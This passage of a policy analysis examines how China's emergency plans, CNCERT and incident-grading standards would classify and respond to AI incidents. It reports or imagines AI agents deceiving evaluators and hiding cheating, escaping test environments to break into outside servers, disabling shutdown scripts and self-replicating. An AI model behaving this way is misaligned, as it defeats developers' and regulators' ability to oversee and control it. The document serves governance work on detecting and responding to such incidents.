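In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the National Emergency Response Plan (国家突发事件总体应急预案, 2025), replacing a plan from 2005. A newsletter from Peking University's Institute of Urban Governance (2025) noted that the plan ranks high because the Party and state issued it together. The plan covers the central leadership's response to extraordinarily serious emergencies and guides everyone else's work.

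AI appears once in the published text, in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. Local authorities and the relevant departments are to improve their monitoring networks, pool their information and strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" of a long list of subjects that starts with the weather and ends with "financial anomalies, network data security, artificial intelligence security" (金融异动、网络数据安全、人工智能安全). They are also to combine specialist monitoring with reports from the public, share what they find, spot early signs of an emergency, and suggest warnings and countermeasures.

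The plan requires nothing else for AI specifically. It doesn't specify what to measure, and it places the duty on authorities, so developers have no new obligation to test models or hand over results. The plan also doesn't define "AI security", and *anquan* is as broad here as in other Chinese texts.

Some foreign readers have read much more into this passage. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) describes China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, and reads the list as treating AI security as "a potential national disaster". Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that China classes AI incidents alongside natural disasters, and infer that its leaders are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* is more careful, saying that AI is among the risks that need monitoring and that this signals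 its "integration into emergency planning".

AI is on the plan's monitoring list, but it is not among the official emergency categories in section 1.3. Being on the list does not make something a type of emergency, since the list also includes traffic conditions and where people are and how they move. The treatment of data security is stronger evidence that AI is not an official category. The drafters put data security next to AI on the monitoring list, but they also included it in section 1.3, which counts cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents as accidents, and they could have added AI there but did not.

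The system can still cover AI incidents. The list of accidents is open-ended, and an AI system that breaks into a network causes a cybersecurity incident regardless of how the plan labels it. The general definition in Article 2 could cover a catastrophe of almost any origin. In these cases, however, AI is treated as a possible cause of an emergency and has no category of its own.

### No dedicated AI plan

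The national plan is general. Under it, special plans cover particular kinds of emergency, and individual ministries write departmental plans. Cybersecurity, for example, has its own national emergency plan. The government does not appear to have published a special or departmental plan for AI as of early December 2026. TC260's Response Guide is the closest equivalent, but it is not binding and cannot assign duties to ministries or provinces.

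The general plan leaves it to the special and departmental plans to set the conditions for starting each level of national response and the detailed duties of each department. The bodies that write those plans must also organise regular drills. Without a plan specific to AI, the system has no response conditions or departmental duties specific to AI, and nobody is required to rehearse an AI emergency as such, although a cybersecurity drill could include one.

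Adding a plan would not require a new law, because Article 26 already lets the State Council organise special plans and its departments write their own. Provinces have also been updating their rules. Gansu's *甘肃省突发事件应急预案管理实施办法* (2025), which applies the national plan locally, provides for adding and removing special plans.

The emergency ministry itself is focused on other kinds of emergency. Xinhua's *China steps up efforts to build stronger emergency response system* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its vice-minister, Song Yuanming, presented its priorities for the next five years, which include better disaster warnings and a regulation on how companies must look for major accident hazards. The priorities mention AI as a way to develop rescue equipment. Other officials at the same event wanted AI to help detect earthquakes and fires, according to China Daily's *Nation to strengthen emergency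 response, prevention* (2026). The ministry already has its own AI model, Jiu'an. Jiang's *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (2025) quotes one of the ministry's directors calling it the "intelligent brain" of the national command headquarters.

Song also said that 31 government departments had issued 67 standards for identifying major accident hazards. An inspector in a mine or a chemical plant can therefore check for defined warning signs. An inspector in an AI laboratory would need similar standards, such as one that classifies a model able to disable its own shutdown script as a major hazard.

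### The political mandate

The leadership has asked for more than the plan provides. On 28 February 2025, three days after the plan came out, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. Concordia AI reports that the session placed AI risks under "public security", alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, and called for prevention before harm occurs. The session is stronger evidence than the monitoring list that leaders see AI as a source of public danger. It does not change the legal categories, however, because "public security" here covers subjects from several of them.

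Xi then gave his instruction on AI emergencies at another Politburo session in April 2025. The State Council later published a white paper on national security. Zhang and colleagues quote its aim of "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for new technologies such as AI. "Tiered management" is consistent with the practice of grading emergencies, but the quoted phrase doesn't define any tiers.

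In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but the article creates no new requirements and so does not turn these aims into duties. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it mostly promotes AI through support for basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, though it also calls for stronger ethical rules and safety oversight. Regulations or standards will probably follow, according to the blog. For emergency response, the article therefore provides little more than a legal basis for later rules.

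The next commitment came in the draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which went to the legislature in March 2026. It called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", including safety monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*. Five-year plans steer ministries' budgets and work programmes, so this commitment matters more than a line in a speech. But the same draft made spreading AI through the economy a top national priority, and a ministry could meet that goal while delaying the emergency system.

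In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi again called for work on a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xinhua quotes him using much the same words as fifteen months earlier. Leaders often repeat stock phrases, so this alone is weak evidence that the system was still inadequate. But China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, which suggests he thought the existing one was inadequate.

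Chen saw a political threat in hostile forces using generative AI to spread rumours cheaply and on a large scale. He also warned that AI makes it faster to find flaws in computer systems and write malicious software. The Straits Times reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to critical infrastructure. A system built to his specification would cover serious cyberattacks and also police speech.

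By November, officials were also citing real incidents. Wang Ruomeng of the state planning commission said that several AI security incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped respond to one of them, according to 东方财富网's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026).

### How well the system fits AI

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is a good test of the emergency law and plan. 上游新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) summarises a brief on the intrusion that a UN scientific panel published in September. The brief describes an agent that deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating, though no human instructed it to at any step.

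If a Chinese developer's agent carried out a similar intrusion from a data centre in Guizhou and officials treated it as an accident, the law would let them ban the use of the servers, close the site, demand the developer's logs and call in outside specialists. The Interim Measures give them no comparable powers over an unreleased model. Article 60 of the law is also broader than the reporting duty in those measures, because it applies to any organisation and covers abnormal situations that could lead to an emergency. A model's escape during internal testing could qualify if it threatened serious harm to society.

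Two provisions of the national plan suit frontier AI well. Local authorities must immediately report any event that could grow into a major one, even if it doesn't yet meet the grading criteria. They should also raise the response level decisively for improbable, high-risk and extreme events. An escaped agent might do almost no damage in its first hour, so a response that waited for measurable losses would start too late.

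The first difficulty is location. Chinese emergency management relies on the government of the place where an emergency happens, because local officials know the area and can reach it first. In this example, the developer might be in Hangzhou, the servers in Guizhou and the victims in five other provinces. When an emergency crosses boundaries, the law gives responsibility to a higher government that covers all the affected areas. That works for a flood moving down a river, but less well when officials can't tell where the agent is, or when it has reached a server abroad, where they cannot seal anything off.

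Reporting may also be too slow. Passing a report from county to city to province may be fast enough for a landslide, but an AI agent could copy itself many times while officials are still confirming the facts. The law helps by allowing officials to skip levels and file reports directly online. The law's coloured warnings cannot help much, because nobody knows what sign, comparable to a rising river, would show that a model is about to acquire a new ability.

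Open-weight models are even harder for the system to handle. Emergency officials are used to controlling the source of a danger, such as a leaking tank or a contaminated well, but there is no single source to control once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

Officials could also be confused about which rules apply. Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that early in the Covid-19 outbreak local governments struggled to decide between the Emergency Response Law and the infectious diseases law. Legislators resolved this in 2024 by giving priority to the specialised health laws. They included no equivalent provision for AI, so officials might have to choose between emergency, cybersecurity and content rules during the first hours of an AI incident.

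The Strategist's article makes a good argument, about Australia, against leaving AI to cybersecurity plans. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon without anyone breaking into a computer or stealing data, a cybersecurity team would have no intrusion to trace, and the people who understood the danger might not be involved. China has the same problem as long as cybersecurity is the nearest category for an AI incident.

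Perhaps the hardest problem is that a private developer will usually see the danger first. Officials can learn of a factory fire from neighbours or an epidemic from hospitals, even if a company keeps quiet. But only the developer may know that its model deceived an evaluator, and even the developer may not know if the model concealed it well. The law requires mines, chemical companies and operators of crowded places to have specific emergency plans (Articles 36 and 37), but it does not list AI developers. They have only the general duty that Article 35 places on every organisation, to look for hazards regularly and report possible emergencies as the rules require.

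That duty could become useful if regulators specified what AI developers should look for. At present, a company could discover in testing that its model is very good at designing pathogens and reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report, because nothing has happened suddenly and nobody has been harmed.

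## The cybersecurity emergency plan and CNCERT as a model

If a Chinese AI agent broke into other people's computers, officials would probably turn first to the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan (国家网络安全事件应急预案, 2017). It is one of the special plans under the general national plan. According to USITO's *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, the CAC sent it to governments at every level in January 2017 and published it that June to meet a requirement of the Cybersecurity Law.

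The plan covers incidents that harm networks, information systems or their data and negatively affect society. The cause can be a person, a fault in software or hardware, or a natural disaster. The plan would therefore cover damage to a company's servers by an AI agent, even if nobody had told the agent to attack them.

China Daily's 2017 summary of the plan lists the main types of incident, such as malware, network attacks, stolen or altered information, and equipment failure. It also lists "content security" incidents, in which people spread banned information online, organise illegal gatherings or stir up sensitive issues in a way that endangers national security or social stability. The plan therefore covers some political speech, though in practice officials may handle it separately. Cangxi county's *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2023), a Sichuan plan based on the national one, leaves the response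 to content incidents to another special plan.

### One incident from detection to review

The WannaCry ransomware is a convenient example because it spread in May 2017, four months after governments received the plan. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to release them. WannaCry reached about 150 countries, and in China it hit the internal networks of many universities and government bodies.

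The first step is detection. Under the Chinese rule that whoever runs a system is responsible for it, each organisation monitors its own network, while CNCERT monitors the internet as a whole. Yan Hanbing, a deputy head of operations at CNCERT, described its monitoring of the WannaCry worm in a state television programme, *让互联网装上“安全网”* (2017). By midday on 13 May, the day after the outbreak, CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks and almost 10,000 infected machines. A day later it put the number of infected machines at about 35,000, out of more than two million attacked.

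An organisation that finds the worm must start containing it and report it. Since November 2025, separate measures have required network operators to make a first report within four hours of any incident graded relatively major or worse, as the law firm 汉坤 (2026) explains. The 2017 plan also includes penalties for people who conceal an incident.

Officials then grade the incident on the same four levels as other emergencies, from ordinary to extraordinarily serious. They may need to warn places the worm hasn't reached while they respond in places it has. For example, a worm may have paralysed one city's hospitals while the next city still has a few hours to install a patch. The plan uses the same four warning colours as the general system (Reuters, 2017).

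The grade also affects who takes command. OpenGov Asia reports that for an extraordinarily serious incident, the plan calls for an emergency headquarters, round-the-clock monitoring and coordination between departments. The CAC coordinates the national response. According to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, MIIT issued its own plan for public networks in November 2017 to implement the CAC's plan. Under MIIT's plan, the ministry's leadership commands the response to the worst incidents on those networks, and its emergency office commands the response to major ones. CNCERT and three other technical institutes only monitor, report and advise.

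Provinces have similar arrangements. They must build teams of experts within a centralised reporting system, according to The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017). In Shanghai Municipality's 2019 plan, the office of the city's cyberspace commission coordinates the departments and sets up an expert group to advise them.

Technical handling of a worm means isolating infected machines, finding the flaw it exploits and getting everyone else to patch it. Public information is part of this work because people need to hear about a patch before they can install it. MIIT rules from 2009, *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法*, already had CNCERT both collect and publish security information.

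Once the danger has passed, officials formally end the response, then investigate and assess what happened. These are separate steps in the local plans, including Guangyuan city's *广元市网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2022). The Guangyuan plan's chapter on prevention covers drills, training and extra precautions at "important and sensitive" times.

### The top grade, and the age of the plan

The criteria for an extraordinarily serious incident mostly concern damage. One applies when important systems suffer losses heavy enough to paralyse them over a wide area and stop them working. Another covers the theft, destruction or falsification of state secrets or important sensitive information, where this creates a very serious threat to national security and social stability. A general clause includes other incidents with comparably grave effects.

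These criteria leave a lot to judgement. A grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, which the CAC attached to a 2023 draft of its reporting rules, repeats them and adds numbers. An incident would normally reach the top grade if, for example:

- critical infrastructure stopped completely for at least six hours;
- at least 10 million people had their water, power, heating or transport disrupted;
- at least 100 million people's personal information leaked;
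- direct losses came to at least 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

Under the guide, an incident can also reach the top grade if hackers alter a government website or online platform to display illegal material and users forward it 100,000 times or view it a million times. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory but had not yet caused any damage would meet none of the numerical thresholds. Officials could use the general clause, but they would have to argue that the threat was very serious without citing any losses.

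It is unclear whether the CAC has revised the plan since 2017. It was still in use in 2023, when Baoqing county's *宝清县网络安全事件应急预案* cited it as a basis. The general national plan and the Cybersecurity Law have both changed since then, though the amended law, in CSET's translation, still has a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The 2017 plan came out five years before ChatGPT, and its list of incident types does not mention AI.

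### CNCERT's daily work

Carnegie Mellon University in the United States set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988, and many countries now have a national one. China formally established CNCERT in 2002. It belonged to the telecoms authorities until 2018, when the leadership moved it under the CAC. CNCERT, which has 31 provincial branches, describes itself as a non-governmental technical centre, but it is part of the state's emergency system.

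Much of CNCERT's value comes from the organisations that send it information. Under the 2009 rules, these include telecoms operators, domain name registries and registrars, and the provincial communications authorities. CNCERT combines and analyses their reports, then publishes what others need to know. Combining reports can show, for example, that forty operators have the same strange connections, when each operator may see only a few.

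MIIT's 2017 measures on monitoring and handling public internet cybersecurity threats (*公共互联网网络安全威胁监测与处置办法*) list what CNCERT and its partners look for, including malicious internet addresses and domains, phishing emails, viruses, and the servers that criminals use to control hijacked computers. MIIT addressed the measures to internet and security companies as well as CNCERT and the telecoms operators. These companies can often act directly on a case. For example, if CNCERT traces a phishing site to a domain, the registrar can suspend the domain and the telecoms operators can block the address.

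CNCERT also has contacts abroad. It is a full member of FIRST, a worldwide association of response teams, and helped found a similar group for the Asia-Pacific region. By 2017 it had partnerships with 211 organisations in 72 countries and regions. The national plan depends on such contacts because it requires departments to open international channels of communication when a sudden threat crosses borders. But CNCERT has reportedly developed tools for the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, so some foreign companies may hesitate to send it details of their security weaknesses.

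### CNCERT and AI

CNCERT's AI work includes standards, most importantly version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. An unnamed CNCERT official said in the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, that this version would help build governance across borders, sectors and industries.

CNCERT's absence from the named drafters of version 3.0 is only weak evidence that the CAC is moving AI work away from it. The announcement on Xinhuanet (新华网) does not explain the choice of drafters, and the lead drafter had already changed between the first two versions, so CNCERT's turn may simply have ended.

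CNCERT still has a central place in handling incidents, which is a separate job from drafting a framework. The CAC takes reports of cybersecurity incidents through a hotline, an email address on CNCERT's domain and CNCERT's official WeChat account, among other channels, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. A company whose servers were attacked by an AI agent could use any of these channels today, even if it didn't know the attacker was an AI.

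### Parts of the model that suit AI

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer in Hangzhou and uses a flaw in a common software tool to enter a company's servers in Chengdu. The company sees an intrusion and reports it. CNCERT can compare the report with others, find the addresses the agent is using and ask operators to block them. It can also tell every other user of the tool to fix the flaw. If the agent has moved to a server in Singapore, CNCERT probably already has a contact there.

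The best argument for giving CNCERT a large role in AI emergencies is that this network already exists. Building one from nothing for AI would take years, and the people who would have to block traffic or switch off a rented server are mostly those who do so in ordinary cyberattacks.

Warnings could also be useful before an incident. If a developer published an open-weight model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, nobody could recall it, but CNCERT could tell hospitals and power companies to install patches faster than usual. Xiao Xinguang of the security company Antiy said in the television programme that the WannaCry worm swept through internal networks because their users had relied on being cut off from the internet and had not patched their machines. AI developers who rely on an isolated test environment run a similar risk, as the escape that preceded the July 2026 intrusion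 into Hugging Face showed.

Technical triage, the quick sorting of reports by urgency and cause, also works for incidents involving AI agents, as long as the agents behave like other intruders. An agent still needs a network connection and a computer to run on. Blocking is less effective if the agent can change its methods within minutes or hide in traffic to a legitimate cloud service, but response teams have some experience with human hackers who do the same.

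### Where a computer emergency team falls short

The difficulties begin when CNCERT has to explain why the agent attacked. An analyst can read a computer virus's code to see what it does, but nobody can do the same with the billions of trained numbers that produce a model's behaviour. If the model can recognise tests, passing them would be weak evidence that it was safe to switch back on. CNCERT could count infected machines in the WannaCry outbreak, but no similar count would show whether a model is deceptive or misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

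Investigators would want the developer's training logs, earlier test results and perhaps the model itself, but CNCERT's usual sources don't include any of these. Operators and registries can report on traffic, but training takes place inside the developer's data centre and may leave no sign on the public internet. The government's power to demand information under the Emergency Response Law is useful after an attack, but much less so when a developer has only seen worrying behaviour in a test.

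Recalling an open-weight model is another problem. Defenders could stop WannaCry from spreading by patching the flaw on each machine. The same approach works against an open-weight model that attacks computers, because the victim's machine needs the repair. It does nothing if somebody uses the model at home to design a pathogen, because no software patch would protect the people at risk.

A response team does not need to have all the relevant expertise itself. Shanghai's team can call on its expert group, and in 2010 MIIT set up a national group of 20 experts from CNCERT, research institutes, telecoms operators, equipment makers and security firms. The CAC could add AI researchers to such groups fairly easily, which would answer much of the objection about skills. However, many of the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it. An expert group would need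 members from rival companies or universities, and the developer would have to give them access to confidential information.

Solving the problem of access would require a rule, even with outside experts. MIIT set a recent precedent when data leaks and theft became a separate concern, by writing an emergency plan specifically for them in the industries it oversees, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. The plan has the usual four grades and a chain of command, but it defines an incident by what happens to the data and makes the organisation that handles the data primarily responsible for its security.

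An AI emergency plan based on the cybersecurity plan could keep CNCERT's contacts and warnings and define an incident by what the model does, including during internal testing. It would also have to require developers to keep their training logs and give them to investigators. Otherwise, investigators would have only the evidence the agent left on its victims' servers.

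## How an AI incident would be classified and graded

Chinese companies and officials already share a standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 20986-2023* (2023) sorts them into ten categories and four grades, and TC260 based its Response Guide for generative AI on it. A response team uses the category to choose a plan. The grade determines how urgently people act and, under separate rules, whether the company must report the incident to the government.

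### Ten categories

TC260 manages the standard, which took effect in December 2023 and replaced a less formal document from 2007. CNCERT, several power companies and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. It is a recommended standard, so compliance is voluntary.

The standard defines an incident much as the 2017 cybersecurity plan does, and both require actual harm. A draft Beijing standard on government emergency plans, *政务部门信息安全应急预案编制指南* (2025), lists all ten categories with their subtypes. The AI examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from either standard.

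| Category | Some of its subtypes | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | Viruses, worms, ransomware | Ransomware locks the servers that run a chatbot |
| Network attacks | Phishing, exploited flaws, denial of service, supply chain attacks | A hacker breaks in and alters a model |
| Data security | Leaks, theft, tampering, data poisoning | Someone plants false material in training data |
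| Information content | "Reactionary" propaganda, pornography, false information, fraud | A chatbot spreads a rumour |
| Equipment faults | Technical faults, physical damage | Cooling fails in a data centre |
| Rule-breaking operations | Abuse or forgery of permissions, unauthorised use of resources, operator mistakes | An agent uses an account it has no right to use |
| Hidden hazards | Network vulnerabilities, settings that break the rules | A test environment has a hole that a model could use to get out |
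| Abnormal behaviour | Unusual access or traffic | An agent contacts an unfamiliar server |
| Force majeure | Natural disasters, accidents, epidemics | A flood closes a data centre |
| Other | Anything else | A failure that nobody anticipated |

In 2023 the drafters added categories for rule-breaking operations, hidden hazards and abnormal behaviour, which suit AI agents better than most of the older ones. For example, an agent can misuse a password without using a virus, and its developer may notice only some unusual traffic. The drafters also added data poisoning that year, as a subtype of data security.

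However, the standard's category for hidden hazards doesn't fit the definition of an incident well, because a flaw that nobody has exploited hasn't harmed anyone yet. The standard also grades incidents mostly by the damage they cause.

### Three factors and four grades

The standard grades an incident by the importance of what it affected, the business loss, and the social harm. Importance has three levels. The 2007 version defined this factor as the importance of the "information system", which the drafters changed to the "affected object". The broader term may make the standard easier to apply to AI incidents, where the damaged object could be a model or a dataset.

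The CAC's final rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents use the same three factors, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. Deloitte's *Management of Cybersecurity Incident Reports* traces the grading guide in the 2023 draft to GB/T 20986-2023. Under that draft guide, an incident reaches a grade if it meets any one of several tests, which use the factors differently. The test for paralysed systems combines importance with loss, but the general clause on grave harm does not require any business loss.

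An incident therefore takes the highest grade for which it passes any one test, even if it scores low on other factors. The Response Guide probably works the same way. Its example of a Grade 1 incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and a service can spread such misinformation without losing money.

The examples below for Grades 1 and 2 come from the Response Guide, as reported by AI Safety in China, and those for Grades 3 and 4 are illustrations. For a rough sense of scale, the right-hand column shows thresholds from ordinary cybersecurity. Those for the top two grades come from Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*, and the limit for Grade 4 comes from the Beijing draft.

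| Grade | Example for generative AI | People affected by a leak of personal information |
|---|---|---|
| 1, extraordinarily serious | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | At least 100 million |
| 2, major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data | At least 10 million |
| 3, relatively major | A chatbot leaks the records of two million users | About 1 million to 10 million |
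| 4, ordinary | A chatbot gives a few dozen people false medical information | Under 1 million |

### The Response Guide's version for generative AI

TC260 opened the draft guide for comment on 18 December 2024 and gave the public less than two weeks to respond, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. It adopted the final version on 15 September 2025 and released it a week later. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* says the guide is meant to help implement the Interim Measures. The guide covers companies that provide generative AI services and government departments that respond to incidents.

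Summaries of the guide differ on how many types of incident it covers. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues count ten, while AI Safety in China describes three. The guide's wording probably explains the difference. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide lists content security, data security and cyberattack incidents "among others" and refers to the classification section of GB/T 20986-2023. It therefore adopts all ten of the standard's categories but highlights the three that TC260 presumably considers most relevant to chatbots and image generators.

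Content security covers the types of illegal and harmful information listed in existing AI standards. TC260 also included AI "sharing cyberattack, hacking, or data theft techniques" in this category, extending it beyond political and moral content. Data security covers leaks, tampering and poisoned data. Cyberattack incidents include tampering with a model and denial of service, in which attackers overload a system until it stops working.

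In those cyberattack examples, the AI service is the victim. Zhang and colleagues list AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents the guide covers, but AI Safety in China found only brief references to them. A model that explains hacking to a user fits easily under content security, but it's less clear where a model that does the hacking itself belongs, although the wider standard has categories for both network attacks and rule-breaking operations.

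### What a provider has to do

Suppose a company's health chatbot starts recommending a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) reports that the 2024 draft included a similar case study about misleading medical information.

Before an incident, the company should have a response strategy, an incident response team, and rules for when to involve more senior people. It should train staff, hold drills and keep its library of test questions up to date. The draft also called for arrangements to work with outside organisations. For details on managing incidents, the final guide refers companies to GB/T 20985.1-2017, a general standard on handling information security incidents.

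While the chatbot is running, the company should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic in real time, with automatic alerts. In this case, the outputs would matter most. An unexpected change in the parameters could be a sign that someone had tampered with the model, and strange traffic could be a sign of an intruder or an agent contacting computers it shouldn't.

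Once the company detects the dangerous answers, its response team classifies and grades the incident and starts the matching plan. It could suspend the chatbot, retrain the model and tell the regulator. Afterwards, it should audit the incident, share the lessons, and update its manuals and training. It would also make sense to add the painkiller question to the test library, so that later versions of the model do not repeat the mistake.

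AI Safety in China describes the guide as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but the guide is not binding. The legal duty to report comes from Article 14 of the Interim Measures for illegal content, and from the November 2025 reporting measures for cybersecurity incidents. The November 2025 measures do not cover Grade 4 incidents. They apply to Chinese and foreign companies that operate networks or provide online services in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

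Chambers explains that operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, instead of the usual four, to report an incident to their sector's regulator and the police. Other operators report to the local CAC office. The 2023 draft had given everyone one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than the foreign ones Zhang and colleagues describe. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, the foreign rules apply specifically to AI developers, while the Chinese deadlines apply to network operators in general.

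A report to the CAC must describe the affected systems, the harm so far, the measures taken and how well they worked. It must also state the type and grade of the incident, so the company makes the initial judgement. A company that can't decide between Grade 3 and Grade 4 has an incentive to choose Grade 4, which it does not have to report. The Beijing draft sensibly handles a similar problem inside a government department by requiring staff who cannot yet determine the grade to immediately send the basic facts to the department's leadership group.

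### Two incidents and their grades

In one hypothetical case, a popular video service generates thousands of realistic clips of a dam collapsing during a flood. Millions of people see them, and many flee a city that was in no danger. In another, a Chinese developer is testing an unreleased agent on programming problems. The agent finds a hole in the test environment, gets onto the internet and enters a furniture company's server, where it reads some files that help with its task. It deletes nothing and doesn't disrupt the company's business.

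| | False dam videos | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Information content | Network attack or rule-breaking operation |
| Importance of the affected service or data | High, with tens of millions of users | Low, an ordinary company server |
| Business loss | Low | Low |
| Social harm | Very high | None visible |
| Likely grade | 1 | 4 |
| Duty to report | Yes, if the videos are illegal content (Article 14) | None under the 2025 measures |

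The videos would reach Grade 1 through social harm alone. They closely resemble the Response Guide's example, if officials see the panic as a threat to national security. Under the CAC's 2023 draft, provincial cyberspace or police authorities could decide that illegal content on a hacked website had spread exceptionally widely, even if it had not reached a numerical threshold. Officials are used to making such judgements about content. They might also apply the four-hour deadline, but this is less certain because the video service kept working normally.

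None of the three criteria would raise the agent's grade. The Beijing draft assigns Grade 4 even when hackers break into a government website or system and plant a backdoor, creating a serious hidden danger. An agent that only read some files at a furniture company would be unlikely to rank higher. The grade could rise if the agent had entered a power company or taken important data, or if officials decided that the escape itself was a grave threat to national security.

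The developer might not record an incident, because its own systems suffered no loss and the Response Guide is about services, whereas this agent was still in testing. The furniture company could record a minor intrusion by an unknown hacker, and CNCERT might receive no report from either.

There is a reasonable case for the low grade, because minor intrusions are common and officials need to save their emergency teams for the attacks that close hospitals. If they treated every harmless break-in as a national emergency, they would soon stop paying attention to the grades.

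But a low grade makes less sense when the intruder is a model. The furniture company avoided serious damage because the agent's task happened to require just a few files, and the same model could do far more harm with a different task. The developer can also run hundreds of copies of it, each able to find the same kind of security hole. Officials most need to know that the model can escape and break into other computers, which the three criteria do not measure.

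The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a more serious case of this kind. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that The Straits Times mentions, got out of a British test environment that August.

### How far the guide reaches

Concordia AI judged that the guide mainly addresses known and near-term risks. Apart from the brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, it found nothing on dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons, or on loss of control. It still expects the classification and procedures to build capacity that China could later use for frontier risks.

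Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guide more narrowly, at least in its headline. The guide also covers data poisoning and model tampering, which "content control" leaves out, though the case studies Werner describes from the 2024 draft do concern content, specifically biased output and false information.

Concordia AI's judgement seems right. A company that follows the guide will have a response team, a list of people to call and some practice in making decisions quickly, which would help if an agent escaped. Monitoring traffic might even reveal the escape. But the containment measures, such as retraining, would do little to help the agent's victim, and neither would the remedies in Article 14.

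### What a frontier category would need

A category for frontier incidents would have to include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Chinese practice already has categories that could cover them, such as the national standard's hidden hazards and the fifth, "self-managed" grade that the Beijing draft adds for faults and data breaches too small for Grade 4. A developer could record a model's failed escape attempt in the same way. But departments handle self-managed incidents internally, so a regulator would also need to specify which near misses a developer must report.

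Chinese officials have already acted on an AI danger before a disaster occurred. Early in 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. However, anyone could download OpenClaw and see how it behaved, while a near miss inside a developer's laboratory is much easier to hide.

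Developers will be reluctant to report embarrassing events if they expect to be punished. The EU code addresses this by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues also recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved. China could combine this protection with its existing penalties for concealment, so that a developer would be safer reporting an escape than hiding it.

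The category would also need to cover incidents inside laboratories, including during training and testing. Zhang and colleagues propose dedicated channels between frontier developers and the authorities, and suggest restricting the use of a critically dangerous model even by the developer's own staff. Under a rule like that, the developer in the example would have to report the escape without waiting for the furniture company to notice it.

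A regulator could use capability thresholds, which are set levels of dangerous ability, to grade an incident that has caused no loss. It could give a higher grade to an escape by a model that is very good at hacking than to the same escape by a weak one. It could also consider how far the model got. A Shanghai AI Laboratory study, summarised by AI Safety in China, divides self-replication by agents into four stages: recognising that the situation calls for action, forming an intention to replicate, making a copy, and checking that the copy achieved its purpose. An incident scale could use similar stages and grade a completed copy higher than a failed attempt.

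On such a scale, the agent that entered the furniture company's systems might reach Grade 2, because it got out of its test environment and broke into an outside server. An agent that tried to bypass an access restriction within the test environment and gave up might stay at Grade 4. The scale would need this distinction because more than half of the 21 models in the Shanghai study showed some tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication in its test scenarios. If developers had to report every such result as an emergency, regulators would have trouble finding the important ones.

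TC260 does not appear to have issued a later standard or draft with these features. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that escape from tests, but it grades risks, not incidents. In January 2026 the committee circulated a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). Its drafters include CNCERT, two large state-owned banks, and the data centres of the emergency and education ministries. The title and drafters suggest that the guide is mainly for organisations that use AI, rather than laboratories that develop frontier models.

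China has also taken the subject to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telecoms standards. Two months after the Response Guide came out, MIIT and a Chinese telecoms group proposed international guidelines on managing security incidents in generative AI, in ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item X.sim-gai* (2025). By August 2026 the text had reached its second revision, ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026). The full title still refers to generative AI "services", so the guidelines may also not cover an agent that escapes before release.

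## Reporting flaws in AI models: the 2021 software vulnerability rules as a precedent

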